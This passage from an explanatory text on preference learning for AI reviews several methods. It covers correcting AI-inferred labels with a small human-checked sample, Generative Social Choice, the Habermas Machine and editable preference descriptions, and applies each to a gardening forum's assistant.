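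$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(\tilde x_j, f_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(x_i, y_i) - \ell(x_i, f_i)\big]$$

where $\ell(x, f)$ is the DPO loss on a pair if the inferred label is right, and $\ell(x, y)$ is the loss if the person's label is right.

Each term in the second sum is zero when the two labels agree. If the evaluator chose A and the person chose B, the bracket equals $s(A) - s(B)$, the lead the model being trained gives to A. Training then reduces that lead. With 200 checked pairs and 10,000 inferred labels, each checked pair has 50 times the weight of an inferred label.

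This weight creates a risk that a flexible model could keep reducing the loss by memorising the 50 pairs with disagreements, without learning what they have in common, because the lead has no lower limit. A developer would need to stop training early or limit the size of the correction, and to test the model on other pairs that members had labelled.

The full method also adjusts for differences between the two sets of answers. This would matter if members judged real forum replies while the inferred labels covered answers written by a language model.

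*DeDPO* (2026) uses a similar correction to train diffusion models, which generate images. Training with the correction clearly beat training on uncorrected AI labels and matched or exceeded training on data labelled entirely by people. These results are encouraging, but an AI evaluator may predict people's choices between images much better than an archive predicts a forum's choices between answers.

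A small sample also can't correct every topic separately. If the archive overstated support for A on tomatoes and understated it on roses, the errors could cancel out in the average and go uncorrected. Dividing 200 checks evenly among ten topics gives each one 20 checks and a standard error of about 11 points. The forum would do better to concentrate its checks on the few topics where a mistake would matter most.

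### Generative Social Choice

All these corrections start with text that people wrote for another purpose. A developer can instead ask people to write about their views, then infer their preferences from the writing and have people rate the results. The writers then know about the project from the start.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) tried this with opinions on abortion. They recruited 100 US residents through Prolific in August 2024 and balanced the sample by gender and vote in the 2020 presidential election. Participants answered open questions, summarised their position, and rated five example statements on a seven-point scale, giving reasons for their ratings. The median participant spent 26 minutes on the written answers.

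To test how well GPT-4o could infer preferences, the researchers hid one of each person's five ratings and asked the model to predict it. The average error was 0.93 points. When a person had rated two statements differently, the predictions put them in the right order 87.4% of the time.

That is far better than most methods do at predicting votes, but GPT-4o had the person's other four ratings and the reasons for them, as well as the text. The statements also expressed distinct positions on a divisive subject, so they were probably easier to tell apart than two helpful answers about tomatoes.

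Fish and colleagues then used the predictions to write five statements that together represented the participants:

1. GPT-4o wrote candidate statements for groups of people with similar views.
2. The process chose the candidate with the best predicted rating among its 20 strongest supporters.
3. It assigned those 20 people to the statement, set them aside and repeated the steps with everyone else.

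The researchers proved that, if the model's answers were perfect, no group of 20 or more people would be left out in the sense that they all rated the same alternative statement at or above some level and all rated their assigned statement below it.

A new sample of 100 people rated the finished statements. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for five statements that GPT-4o had written from the first sample's answers in a single step, so the elaborate process added only a little. The people who wrote the original answers did not rate the statements, so the test shows that the statements suited the wider population but not whether GPT-4o had understood each writer.

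For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend that participants vote on the final statements alongside statements written by other participants. A group the model had overlooked could then show that it preferred a different statement.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, applied a similar process to drug reviews and to comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They could not ask the writers to rate the resulting statements, so they had GPT-4o predict the ratings, using a different and more expensive procedure from the one used to choose the statements. By these predicted ratings, the new process beat four alternatives. However, the two procedures' predictions for the same people had a relatively low correlation, so at least one procedure must often have been wrong. A few dozen ratings from the writers would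 have helped to show which was more accurate.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Habermas Machine, a system that helps small groups, usually of five people, agree on a statement about a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system gets ratings from the same people whose preferences it infers.

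Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. A language model writes many candidate group statements, and a reward model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the top statements. The members rate and rank these themselves, then write criticisms of the winner. The system writes revised statements, and the members rank those too.

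In a comparison with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more than with the mediators' statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

The criticisms improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64–68% of cases. To check that people didn't just prefer whatever came later, Tessler and colleagues ran a separate experiment, in which statements that took the criticisms into account ranked above new statements that did not. The criticisms also gave minorities more influence. On average 29% of a group held the minority view, and that view had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

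The reward model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model. This suggests that direct labels can be worth collecting even when a strong general model is available.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that the reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views. It suggests letting participants see and correct the rankings predicted for them, and asking someone for more information when the model is uncertain. Asking in uncertain cases would improve individual predictions but would not fairly estimate the model's overall error, because those cases are not a random sample. Participants don't normally rate the candidate statements that lose the simulated election. Showing them a few candidate statements at random would reveal whether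 the model was rejecting ones they would have liked.

The gardening forum could use this procedure to agree on when its assistant should recommend a product. Members' rankings of the statements would also supply preference pairs, and the statements would be based on opinions that members wrote for that purpose.

### Inferred preferences that people can edit

Correcting a general description of your preferences, such as "you prefer advice that doesn't involve buying anything", is easier than correcting a predicted ranking for each of 30 statements. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way to write such descriptions and turn people's edits back into numbers that a preference model can use.

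A language model lists reasons for choosing one option over the other in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. The method finds the direction in an embedding that corresponds to each dimension and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn from a person's choices how much weight they give each one.

After each choice, the person sees what the model would infer about the three dimensions on which the options differ most. In one version of the experiment, people could keep or remove each inference. In the other, they could change it on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". With $\theta$ for the person's weights and $\bar\theta$ for the weights their edits imply, training minimises

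$$-\sum_{t}\log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term fits the weights to the choices, the second keeps them small, and the third pulls them towards the person's edits. The parameters $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

In two experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted a choice it had not learned from.

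| Change to the model | Gain in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | 8.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Adding edits: keep or remove | 4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding edits: five-level scale | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

Random dimensions are a weak comparison for the named ones. A stronger comparison is a standard statistical method that keeps the directions in which the options vary most. The named dimensions were more accurate than this method for dilemmas but only about as accurate for films. Naming the dimensions made the edits possible, and the edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from.

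In the film experiment, letting participants keep or remove inferences about their tastes did not improve predictions, yet they clearly preferred the edited summaries to the unedited ones. The comparison is not exact, because the summaries came from the settings used during the experiment, while the researchers chose the settings for the accuracy figures afterwards. Still, the result is a reason for caution about asking people to approve a description of themselves. They may well approve of a summary because it describes the taste they would like to have, or because they helped to write it.

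The gardening forum could apply the method to pairs inferred from its archive and show the resulting descriptions to a random sample of members. The dimensions could come from members' written reasons, like those Zhang and colleagues collected, instead of a language model's guesses. If most members changed "members dislike brand names" to "members don't mind brand names after a diagnosis", the forum would learn something that 200 choices between A and B might not reveal. It should then test the edited description on new pairs that members have judged, because their approval of the wording doesn't show that it predicts their choices.
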